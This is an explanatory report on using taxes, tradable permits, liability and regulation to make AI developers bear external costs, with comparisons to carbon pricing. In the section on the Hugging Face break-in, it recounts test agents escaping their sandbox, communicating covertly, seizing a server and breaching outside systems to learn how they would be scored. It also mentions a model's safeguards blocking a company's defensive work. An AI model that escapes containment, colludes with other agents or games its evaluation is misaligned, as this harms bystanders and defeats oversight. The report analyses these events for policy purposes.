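# Using regulation to internalise the external costs of AI: instruments, costs and side effects

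## External costs of AI and the tools for charging them

An external cost, or externality, is a cost of an activity that falls on people who neither chose the activity nor are compensated for it. The textbook case is factory smoke, which makes the neighbours cough and dirties their washing at no expense to the factory's owner. Internalising an external cost means making whoever causes it bear it, so that they take it into account in their decisions. Governments have for decades used taxes, tradable permits, lawsuits and rules to do this with pollution. Economists and lawmakers now ask how far the same tools suit artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models.

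### Pigou's argument

The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who set it out most fully in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou saw that an investment can bring its owner a different return from the one it brings society. He proposed taxing investments whose private return is higher than their social return and subsidising those whose private return is lower. Economists call a tax equal to an activity's external cost a Pigouvian tax.

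A hypothetical example shows why anyone would want to charge developers for external costs. A developer wants to test how well its new model can hack into computers, and the results are worth $5 million to it. If it runs the test in a loosely sealed environment, there is a 2% chance that the model escapes and does $400 million of damage to other companies, an expected cost to others of $8 million. The developer can cut that chance to 0.1% by spending $1 million on better sealing, and a further $1 million would eliminate it.

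| Choice | Gain to the developer | Expected cost to others | Gain to everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, loosely sealed | $5.0m | $8.0m | −$3.0m |
| Test, well sealed | $4.0m | $0.4m | $3.6m |
| Test, no danger left | $3.0m | 0 | $3.0m |

Left to itself, the developer picks the loose environment, although everyone together would do better with no test at all. This takes no malice or miscalculation, because the $8 million never appears in its accounts. If the developer is charged the expected cost to others, the last column becomes its own payoff, so it pays for good sealing and runs the test. Some risk remains, and by Pigou's reasoning it should, because a further $1 million of precaution would save other people only $400,000.

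Ronald Coase, another British economist, objected in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that the people affected can sometimes settle such a conflict by bargaining, without a tax. The companies at risk could offer the developer $2 million to seal its environment, and both sides would gain. Bargaining works when the parties are few, know of each other and can strike a deal cheaply, but the possible victims of an escaped model do not know they will be harmed until it reaches them.

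Not every harm that people blame on AI is an external cost in Pigou's sense. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the harms from the use of AI into six groups: misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Loss of privacy is a clear example of an external cost. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, copied billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook without asking the people in them, and a lawsuit over the practice ended in a $50 million settlement. Harm from automation is harder to classify. An illustrator who loses work to an image generator neither chose the loss nor gets paid for it, but the illustrator's clients gain from the lower price, and economists usually treat a loss that passes through prices as a question of who should share in the gains. A chatbot's user did choose the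 product, so harm to that user is external only to the extent that it also affects family or strangers, or that the user could not have known of the danger.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case so far comes from security threats. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people store and share AI models and data. An agent is a program in which a model takes actions on a computer by itself. OpenAI was testing two models, including an internal research model it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full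 ability.

OpenAI had warnings of the risk it was taking. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages on an internal server and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the security holes they knew of. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

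Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and could redact non-public details, though METR states that it mentioned every redaction important to its conclusions.

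Most of the cleanup fell to Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the machines the intruder had entered, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the attack, wrote in an article for SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. The attack also affected other bystanders. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had got into four accounts on four outside services.

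It is less certain how much users lost. Lee relayed Hugging Face's statement that nobody's data had been taken. But the company's own timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five customer datasets that the agents accessed, all apparently connected with hacking tests. OpenAI's later report, the fullest of these sources, draws on the agents' own records and describes them copying a large private file from a user's account. This makes it hard to maintain that no data was taken.

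There is no price for the damage either. Hugging Face gave none in its disclosure, and the sums that came up afterwards measure other things. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Clément Delangue, the chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power on behalf of the whole field, so that researchers could build defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed by late July. METR estimated that its investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, but OpenAI, which had caused the trouble, supplied them free and so bore the expense.

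Hugging Face may have gained from the attack. The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents* cites a chart from Delangue, the company's chief executive, in which data uploads rose 58% in the two weeks after the attack. The chart cannot show that the attack caused the rise, and any new business would not help the users who had to check their accounts.

OpenAI also bore some of the cost. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the episode a "warning shot", reports that the company locked away the research model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and delayed its most advanced training runs. California has also sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls inadequate safeguards, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The cost was therefore partly internal. Let *x* be what a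 developer spends on precaution and *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident that remains. If the accident would cost the developer *D* and other people *E*, the best spending for society is the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)(*D* + *E*). A developer that counts only its own losses minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*D* instead. Because *D* is above zero, it takes some care, but it takes too little because it ignores *E*. The tools below are ways of making the developer take *E* into account.

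The harm an AI model causes is harder to measure and trace to its source than the factory smoke in Pigou's example. An opinion article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, points out that anyone could see the smoke, find the factory and measure what came out of it, whereas the engineers who build an AI model cannot predict everything it will do. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose model had carried it out. It found out from OpenAI four days later.

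### The families of instruments

A developer pays a **tax** as it carries on the activity, whether or not anything goes wrong. The amount depends on the base, which is the quantity that a tax, cap or rule applies to, such as the computing power used to train a model. The government must know roughly how much harm to expect from each unit of the base, while the developer needs to know only its own costs to look for the cheapest way to cut its bill.

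Under a **cap**, the authority limits the activity to the total it judges tolerable and divides that total into permits that companies may buy and sell. Trading sets the price of the permits. The developer pays before it acts, by buying permits or by giving up the chance to sell those it holds.

**Liability** is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A court needs evidence of who caused the harm and how large it was, while the developer must estimate its own risk in advance. With insurance, the developer pays a regular premium instead of an uncertain future bill, and the insurer takes over much of the work of estimating the risk.

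**Regulation** here means rules that a public authority sets in advance and enforces itself. Its three common forms cost the developer different things:

- *Disclosure* costs the developer the work of collecting and publishing information, and perhaps some embarrassment. The authority has to know what to ask for, and customers, investors or officials must be able to make sense of the answers.
- *Required testing* makes the developer pay for the tests, and for repairs if the model fails, usually before release. The authority must know which tests reveal a real danger.
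- *Prior approval* is a rule that an activity may begin or expand only after a regulator allows it. The developer pays in paperwork and waiting time, and the regulator needs enough knowledge of each model to say yes or no.

The break-in shows that a tool's effect depends heavily on when it applies. The harm arose during a safety test of a model that OpenAI had no plan to sell, so a duty to test before release would not have caught it, and on its own might have led to more of this kind of testing. Victims could still sue OpenAI for damages afterwards. A tax on computing power would have charged the same amount whether or not the sandbox was secure. These tools can be compared formally when regulators are unsure of both harms and costs, and the result depends on how steeply each of them rises.

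### Two other failures that a charge may leave alone

Safety research creates external benefits, rather than external costs like those of smoke. When one company finds a better way to monitor its agents, its rivals can copy the method for free, so the company captures only part of the value and invests too little in such research. A charge for harm encourages each developer to do research that lowers its own bill, but does not reward it for the benefits to others. Pigou's other tool, the subsidy, is better suited to rewarding those benefits.

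A charge can make this shortage worse. Records of accidents are a form of safety research, and a company that expects to pay for the accidents they reveal has a reason to keep them private. METR's investigators wrote that they worried a harsh report might lead developers to stop inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

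Races between firms are a separate problem and can arise even when no outsider is harmed. Suppose two developers each choose between a careful and a hasty launch. If both are careful, each earns 5. If both are hasty, each earns 3, because accidents scare off customers. If only one is hasty, it earns 7 and the careful one earns 1. Each firm earns more by being hasty, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 3 when they could have had 5. The two firms bear all the losses themselves, so a charge for harm to outsiders would be zero and would not stop the race. A common rule that binds both firms would. According to The National, this is one reason Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for regulation of his own industry, because common rules spare a company from bearing the cost of restraint alone.

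An agreement to slow a race between AI developers can leave the external cost in place. Two developers who agree to slow down will choose the pace that suits them both, which may still be too fast for third parties such as Hugging Face. They could also use the agreement as cover for keeping prices up.

### When a rule costs more than the harm

Precautions can also impose costs. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack against it, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team had to switch to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on such models, but it was still a cost to a company under attack.

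The invented test from earlier shows how a rule that is sensible for one developer can be wasteful for another. Suppose a regulator orders every developer to spend the $1 million on good sealing. For the developer in the table, this prevents $7.6 million of expected harm. A smaller firm with a weaker model might face a 0.05% chance of the same accident, an expected harm of $200,000, and would spend five times that to remove it. Economists call a rule blunt when it burdens harmless activity, misses harmful activity or, as here, treats unequal risks alike. A regulator who knew each firm's risk could exempt the smaller one, but finding out also costs money, and firms have reason to understate the danger. When is regulation a better tool than a tax, a cap or a lawsuit, and when do its costs exceed the harm it prevents?

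## Estimating the harm a developer should pay for

Neither question can be answered without an estimate of the harm. A government needs the estimate to set the rate of a tax, or to judge whether complying with a rule would cost firms more than the harm it prevents. Climate economists face the same problem in estimating the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

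The estimate takes five steps. The estimator identifies the harm and who would bear it, estimates its size, estimates its probability, subtracts the part the developer already bears, and works out how much of the rest a given precaution would remove.

Adding one number to the invented hacking test shows why the last two steps matter. Suppose an escaped model would cost the developer $50 million in delays and lost customers, on top of the $400 million it would cost other companies. With loose sealing and a 2% chance of escape, the expected loss is $1 million for the developer and $8 million for the others. Good sealing costs $1 million and cuts the chance to 0.1%, which saves the developer $950,000 and everyone else $7.6 million. A developer that counted only its own losses would reject good sealing, because it costs $50,000 more than it saves the developer. The right charge is *pE*, the probability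 times the loss to others, because the developer already counts *pD*, its own expected loss. If the victims can sue and win, part of *E* becomes part of *D*, and a tax that ignored this would charge the developer twice for that part.

The harm from real accidents is harder to estimate. Nobody has worked out the cost of the break-in at Hugging Face, and a single case is weak evidence of how often such accidents will happen. The effect of a precaution is also easy to overestimate. For example, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet three days after the company's repairs of 5 July.

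### The value of a statistical life

Where people may die, the second step requires putting a monetary value on a life. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. In an example from the newsletter Platypus Economics, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure does not measure what a particular person would pay to stay alive, or what a family loses when someone dies.

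American agencies routinely put a dollar value on a statistical life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out the method. The department adjusts its value for prices and incomes, which has raised it from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million now. Airbags, for example, cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save roughly 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million a life, so at a value of $10 million a life their benefits far exceed their cost.

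The same multiplication works for a catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from a 1% risk of death and a life worth $10 million. Avoiding that risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Jones points out that this compares a one-off sum with a yearly one. The $100,000 protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life, so if the danger falls in the next 10 to 20 years, it amounts to investing 5–10% of income a year. This estimate does not yet account for how much the spending would reduce the risk.

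### What Jones's model adds

Jones is on leave from Stanford at the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. His two papers on AI risk predate the move, according to Platypus Economics, whose author is a friend of his. Anthropic has an interest in how people answer his question, but the equations are public and anyone can change the inputs.

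In the 2025 paper, one person stands for everybody and divides income between consumption and safety. A single catastrophe may strike at the end of a ten-year period and kill everyone. Jones's baseline has four main assumptions:

- Without spending on safety, the chance of extinction is 1%.
- Half of that risk is removable, however much people spend.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
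- A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and future generations count for nothing.

The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, then satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *δ* is the risk, *V* is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries a deliberately low *η* of 0.01. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of GDP. The full model gives 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which brings the risk down from 1% to 0.67%. Most of the difference comes from *η*, which works out at about 0.28 in the full model. The answer therefore leans on how well money buys safety, and nobody has measured that.

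| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 0.1% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's, also counts | 29.5% |

The fourth row has a zero because spending makes sense in the model only if its first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this return by multiplying three numbers: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6). The product is 3 in the baseline, above the cut-off of 1. With a tenfold lower risk it is 0.3, so the best policy is to spend nothing.

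Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% in 65%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, notes that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones chose the input ranges, so the average is better evidence that the result holds under many different guesses than that 8% is right. He also compares the spending with the response to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a death rate of about 0.3%, though he grants there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount.

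Estimates can be this large without counting trillions of people yet unborn. Jones leaves them out of his baseline, and Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments cannot rely on appeals to the welfare of future people, because such appeals would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

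None of this yet shows how much a developer should pay, because Jones estimates what a whole society should spend. To charge one company, a regulator would need to know how much that company adds to the risk. Nearly all of the harm would be external, since a developer's staff and owners are a few thousand of the eight billion people who would die. Jones leaves the choice of policy open and ends by asking whether to tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

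### How far the probabilities differ

Informed people differ most on the input that matters so much in the table. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, told the BBC that month that 10% did not seem unreasonable. He added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

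Estimates of longer-term catastrophic risk vary even more widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, are closer to LeCun. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and another in which a group of sceptics gave 0.1% and a group of worried experts gave 25%.

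Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. "Doom" means extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over it to others. But Hubinger and the superforecasters both estimated the risk of extinction, and his figure is more than 26 times theirs, even though his covers one decade and theirs the rest of the century.

A tenfold difference in the estimated risk can determine whether a charge stops a training run. Suppose a regulator believes that one run adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction. Counting only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, and valuing each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $34 billion. A charge of that size might well stop the run. If the true probability is 1 in a million, the loss is $3.4 billion, and a large developer might pay it and continue. No existing test of a model can distinguish between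 those two probabilities. The method also fails for large risks, because the value of a statistical life is derived from choices about tiny ones. It would value a 10% risk of death at $1 million per person, which is more than most people could ever pay.

Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants officials to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe, instead of asking for a single probability. He imagines a die with three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. Going by the visible faces, a fair guess at the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but the true chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, depending on the hidden faces. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the upper figure Plausibility and the gap between them ignorance. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% may be quite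 sure of those odds, or may have 0.1% support for catastrophe, 0.3% against it and no idea about the remaining 99.6%. Separate answers would help a regulator see whether new research could change the estimate, but a tax has one rate, so the regulator would still have to pick a point within the range.

### Which harms can be counted now

Computer break-ins are the harm best suited to counting. Lohn observes that they happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics and trace the chain of events. A regulator with the power to demand invoices and timesheets from the cleanup could also work out an average cost per break-in. Deaths and injuries in ordinary accidents can be counted too, and priced using the value of a statistical life.

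Loss of privacy is harder to value because privacy has no market price. Clearview's $50 million settlement was what the two sides would accept to end a lawsuit, which may be far from what the people in the photographs lost. If chatbots sway an election, an analyst might be unable to show that it happened, let alone whether it left the country better or worse off. For AI catastrophes, there is no track record to estimate from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, with separate questions on cybercrime losses, smaller AI accidents and a disaster killing more than 10% of humanity. Separate questions are sensible because a good estimate of cybercrime losses doesn't help to estimate the harm from such a disaster.

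Officials are tempted to leave out harms that are hard to measure, which in practice counts them as zero. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had for years put dollar values on the health benefits of cleaner air, and under President Biden it estimated that a rule on fine particles could bring as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. In January 2026 it announced that it would stop pricing certain health effects of air pollution, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). The agency's reason, quoted in the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026), was that exact figures made the public think it knew more than it did. Publishing a range would address that fair concern. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* objects that counting industry's costs while dropping the health benefits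 biases the analysis towards weaker rules.

### When a partial price makes things worse

With AI the tilt could go the other way, because some of the benefits are as hard to count as the harms. Releasing a model that finds security flaws might earn its developer $5 million, help criminals steal $8 million, and let thousands of small organisations fix holes before anyone attacked them, a benefit worth $20 million. The police can add up the thefts, but no one records the benefit to the small organisations, and the developer earns nothing from it. The release would produce a net gain of $17 million. An $8 million charge for the thefts would leave the developer with a $3 million loss, so it would not release the model and the gain would be lost. In this case, no charge would be better than one that accurately covers the thefts but ignores the unrecorded benefit.

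Whether the charge does damage depends on whether the uncounted effect is a harm or a benefit. If it were another $20 million of harm, a charge of $8 million would be too low but would still push the developer in the right direction. A regulator who cannot tell whether the larger unknowns are harms or benefits cannot be sure that charging for the known harm will help.

Medicine could be the largest of these benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Under a common assumption about how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, the limit is 4.9%. If the same AI also halves the yearly death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because longer lives and a lower risk of extinction are gains of the same kind. Patients would pay for some of those extra years, so only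 part of the gain is external. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumed risk. In a simpler version that places more value on extra income, a yearly extinction risk of 1% justifies running the AI for 40 years and accepting a one in three chance of extinction, while a yearly risk of 2% justifies shutting it down at once. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off.

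Jones gives two reasons to be careful with the benefits. First, waiting may be best if safety research can lower the risk in the meantime, an option his model leaves out. Second, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that the gains from AI will arrive slowly, because growth depends on automating nearly every step of a job, but that someone who uses AI to break one vital step, such as the financial system's computers, can do great harm quickly.

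The usual reply to the whole objection is that any policy implies an estimate, even if the government refuses to make one. A government that charges nothing for an activity treats its net external cost as zero, and one that bans it treats the cost as larger than all the gains. Rules also imply values. For example, a law that makes drivers spend $6 billion a year on airbags to save 5,000 people makes sense only if a life is worth at least $1.2 million. On this view, a government should estimate any missing benefits too, however roughly, and either subtract them from the charge or subsidise them. Many of the benefits are also easier to observe than the objection allows, because purchases of AI products show what people are willing to pay.

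Charging developers nothing assumes the harm is zero, which is also a guess. But an official's guess won't necessarily be better, and officials have their own reasons to prefer a high or low number. After a change of president, the EPA went from publishing an estimate of up to $77 in benefits for each dollar spent on cutting fine particles to publishing no figure.

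## What carbon pricing shows and where the comparison fails

Governments have more practice pricing carbon dioxide emissions than any other external cost. More than 70 schemes now charge for them, split almost evenly between taxes and caps with tradable permits. People who want to charge AI developers for risk often cite these schemes as a model.

### How one price cuts emissions cheaply

Under a carbon tax, the government sets a price per tonne of emissions. Each firm measures its emissions, or calculates them from the fuel it burns, and pays for every tonne. It therefore saves money by cutting emissions wherever that costs less than the tax.

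A cap-and-trade system instead caps total emissions. The authority gives away or auctions permits, each good for one tonne, up to the cap. At the end of the year, every firm hands in a permit for each tonne it emitted. A firm that runs short must buy permits from other firms or pay a penalty. The authority lowers the cap over time.

Suppose a power station and a cement works each emit 100 tonnes, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 to 120. The power station can cut its first tonne for €1, its second for €2, and so on. The same cuts cost the cement works three times as much.

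| Policy | Power station | Cement works | Total cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each must cut 40 tonnes | €820 | €2,460 | €3,280 |
| Both face a price of €60 a tonne | Cuts 60 tonnes for €1,830 | Cuts 20 tonnes for €630 | €2,460 |

Equal cuts and a single price both reduce emissions by 80 tonnes, but the single price costs a quarter less. Under equal cuts, the cement works spends €120 on cutting its fortieth tonne, while the power station could cut one more for €41. Having the power station cut that tonne instead saves €79 and leaves total emissions unchanged. A single price leads the firms to shift cuts in this way until the last tonne costs the same at both.

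Under a cap, the firms reach the same result by trading. If each starts with 60 free permits, the cement works can buy 20 from the power station at €60 each. The power station then spends €1,830 on cuts and earns €1,200 from permits, a net cost of €630 instead of €820. The cement works spends a total of €1,830 instead of €2,460.

A government can tax carbon or cap emissions without knowing what the cuts cost each firm. But a tax leaves it unsure how far emissions will fall, and a cap leaves it unsure how high the price will go. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how to tell which uncertainty does more damage.

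### The record of the EU system

The European Union opened its Emissions Trading System in 2005 for power stations and heavy industry. According to the European Commission's official history, governments had no reliable emissions data, so they set the first caps from estimates and gave almost all the permits away. They issued more permits than firms needed, and because firms could not carry the surplus into the next phase, the price fell to zero in 2007.

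For the second phase, from 2008, the authorities had verified data and lowered the cap. Then the financial crisis cut industrial output, and emissions fell further than planned. The resulting surplus of permits kept the price low for years, at about €5 a tonne for much of the period after 2013.

The EU tightened the system in stages. In 2013 it replaced national caps with a single one and made auctions the normal way to hand out permits. Since 2019 a reserve has taken permits off the market when too many are in circulation, and the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion of them by the end of 2024, according to WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026). *EU-ETS emergency reserve price curbs coal use and shields consumers* puts the average permit price in 2022 at €80.

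Emissions from the power stations and factories in the EU Emissions Trading System fell by 51% between 2005 and 2024. The European Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions under the EU Emissions Trading System* attributes the fall to the carbon price, fuel switching and other climate policies, including support for renewable energy. Recessions also contributed. The German environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributed much of the 2025 fall in industrial emissions to the weak economy.

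To isolate the effect of the carbon price, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it. *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) does this for the sectors the system covers, using emissions from the rest of the economy and each country's economic output. From 2008 to 2016, actual emissions in the covered sectors were 11.5% below the estimate, with an uncertainty range of 5.4% to 16.9%, a saving of about 1.2 billion tonnes.

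Other studies found smaller effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes and estimated the EU system's effect at 7.3%. The average for all the schemes was 10.4%, or 6.8% after a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Whether a scheme was a tax or a trading system did not explain the differences in effect.

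The price therefore reduced emissions, but most of the 51% fall probably had other causes. The research mostly covers years of low prices, so it cannot show how much an €80 price achieved. Bayer and Aklin think even a €5 price had an effect because firms believed that the EU would keep the policy in place and that permits would become expensive.

There is now some reason to doubt that belief. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed to shrink the cap more slowly, lowering the yearly cut from 4.3% of a fixed baseline to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) explains that the present rate would take the cap to zero around 2040, sooner than the law requires. Dwyer's *Q&A* (2026), written for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that the campaign group WWF and other analysts expect about 2 billion tonnes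 of extra emissions. In November a leaked compromise sought to shield industry from rising carbon costs, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

### Leakage and the border charge

Industry's main argument for relief is leakage, the movement of a regulated activity to places or products the rule does not cover. A European steelmaker that pays €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide may lose customers to a foreign rival that pays nothing. The emissions then move abroad, and Europe loses jobs without helping the climate.

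The EU's older defence is to give exposed firms free permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes the usual formula, which multiplies a firm's output by a benchmark for emissions per unit. The EU bases its benchmark on the most efficient 10% of plants. If the benchmark were 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, a mill making 100 tonnes would get 150 permits whatever it emitted. If it emitted 200 tonnes, it would have to buy 50 more, so it would still save money by cutting emissions. The public pays for this protection, though. Since 2013 the EU has given away permits worth about €255 billion, almost as much as the €270 billion it has raised from the system.

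The newer defence is a border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which makes importers pay a carbon price equivalent to the European one. Industriemagazin's *EU-Emissionshandel* reported that its full phase began in 2026 and covers iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen. The charge was due to finish replacing those industries' free permits in 2034, but the Commission now wants to keep some until 2038.

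So far there is little sign of leakage. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) found that the system led regulated manufacturers to cut emissions by 14–16%, with no detectable fall in economic activity and no evidence that they had moved production to unregulated firms or markets. But the study covered French firms between 1996 and 2012, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Permits were mostly free and cheap for much of that time, so the firms had little reason to move production. The result is weak evidence about what an €80 price would do without free permits or a border charge.

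### What carbon has that AI risk lacks

Three features make carbon unusually easy to price:

- A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a firm emits it, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere.
- Firms can measure their emissions at the chimney or calculate them from fuel, and officials can check the result.
- Governments have an official estimate of the damage, the social cost of carbon. Economists calculate it with models that link emissions to warming, and warming to losses such as deaths and failed harvests.

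Official estimates of the social cost of carbon vary widely. The US Environmental Protection Agency put it at about $190 a tonne in 2023, whereas federal agencies used figures between $1 and $7 during Donald Trump's first term, largely because they counted only damage inside the United States and gave less weight to future harm. That gap is at least as wide as the one between Evan Hubinger's and the superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. The EU system does not need such an estimate because lawmakers derive the cap from a climate target. A cap can work without a price on the damage as long as the harm rises and falls with the units it counts.

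Computing power is the most popular base for a charge on AI, but it is not proportional to harm. The invented hacking test uses the same computing power in either sandbox, but expected harm to others is 20 times higher in the loosely sealed one. Trading could therefore increase expected harm without changing total computing, for example if a careful developer sold its computing permits to a careless one. By contrast, the climate was no worse off when the cement works bought permits from the power station.

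Computing power is easy to measure, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls the amount used in training "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because it is even further removed from risk than a model's capabilities are. The paper accepts it as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, and opposes using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

The comparison also fails on efficiency. Halving the carbon dioxide emitted in making the same amount of cement halves the damage, but training the same model with half the computing power leaves it just as dangerous. Bornstein and Bedi credit American limits on chip exports with pushing the Chinese company DeepSeek to match leading models at a fraction of the computing cost. They want a cap on AI computing to encourage such savings, for the sake of the environment and smaller companies. But these savings would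 weaken the cap as a limit on what models can do.

There is no official figure for the harm from one more unit of computing, so a government that taxed computing power could not tell whether the rate was close to the external cost.

### Permits weighted by risk, or lawsuits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a permit system meant to link computing power more closely to harm. A regulator would use computing power and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total computing power available for them. Developers would need tradable permits for these runs. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so that one with strong safeguards needed fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and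 money from permit auctions could pay for auditing and testing in countries that lack them.

Suppose a run uses 100 units of computing power and a permit for one unit costs $1 million. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would pay $50 million, and a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would pay $200 million. The careless developer would save money by adopting safeguards that lowered its multiplier to 0.5, as long as they cost less than $150 million. If the multipliers were right, trading would no longer reward carelessness.

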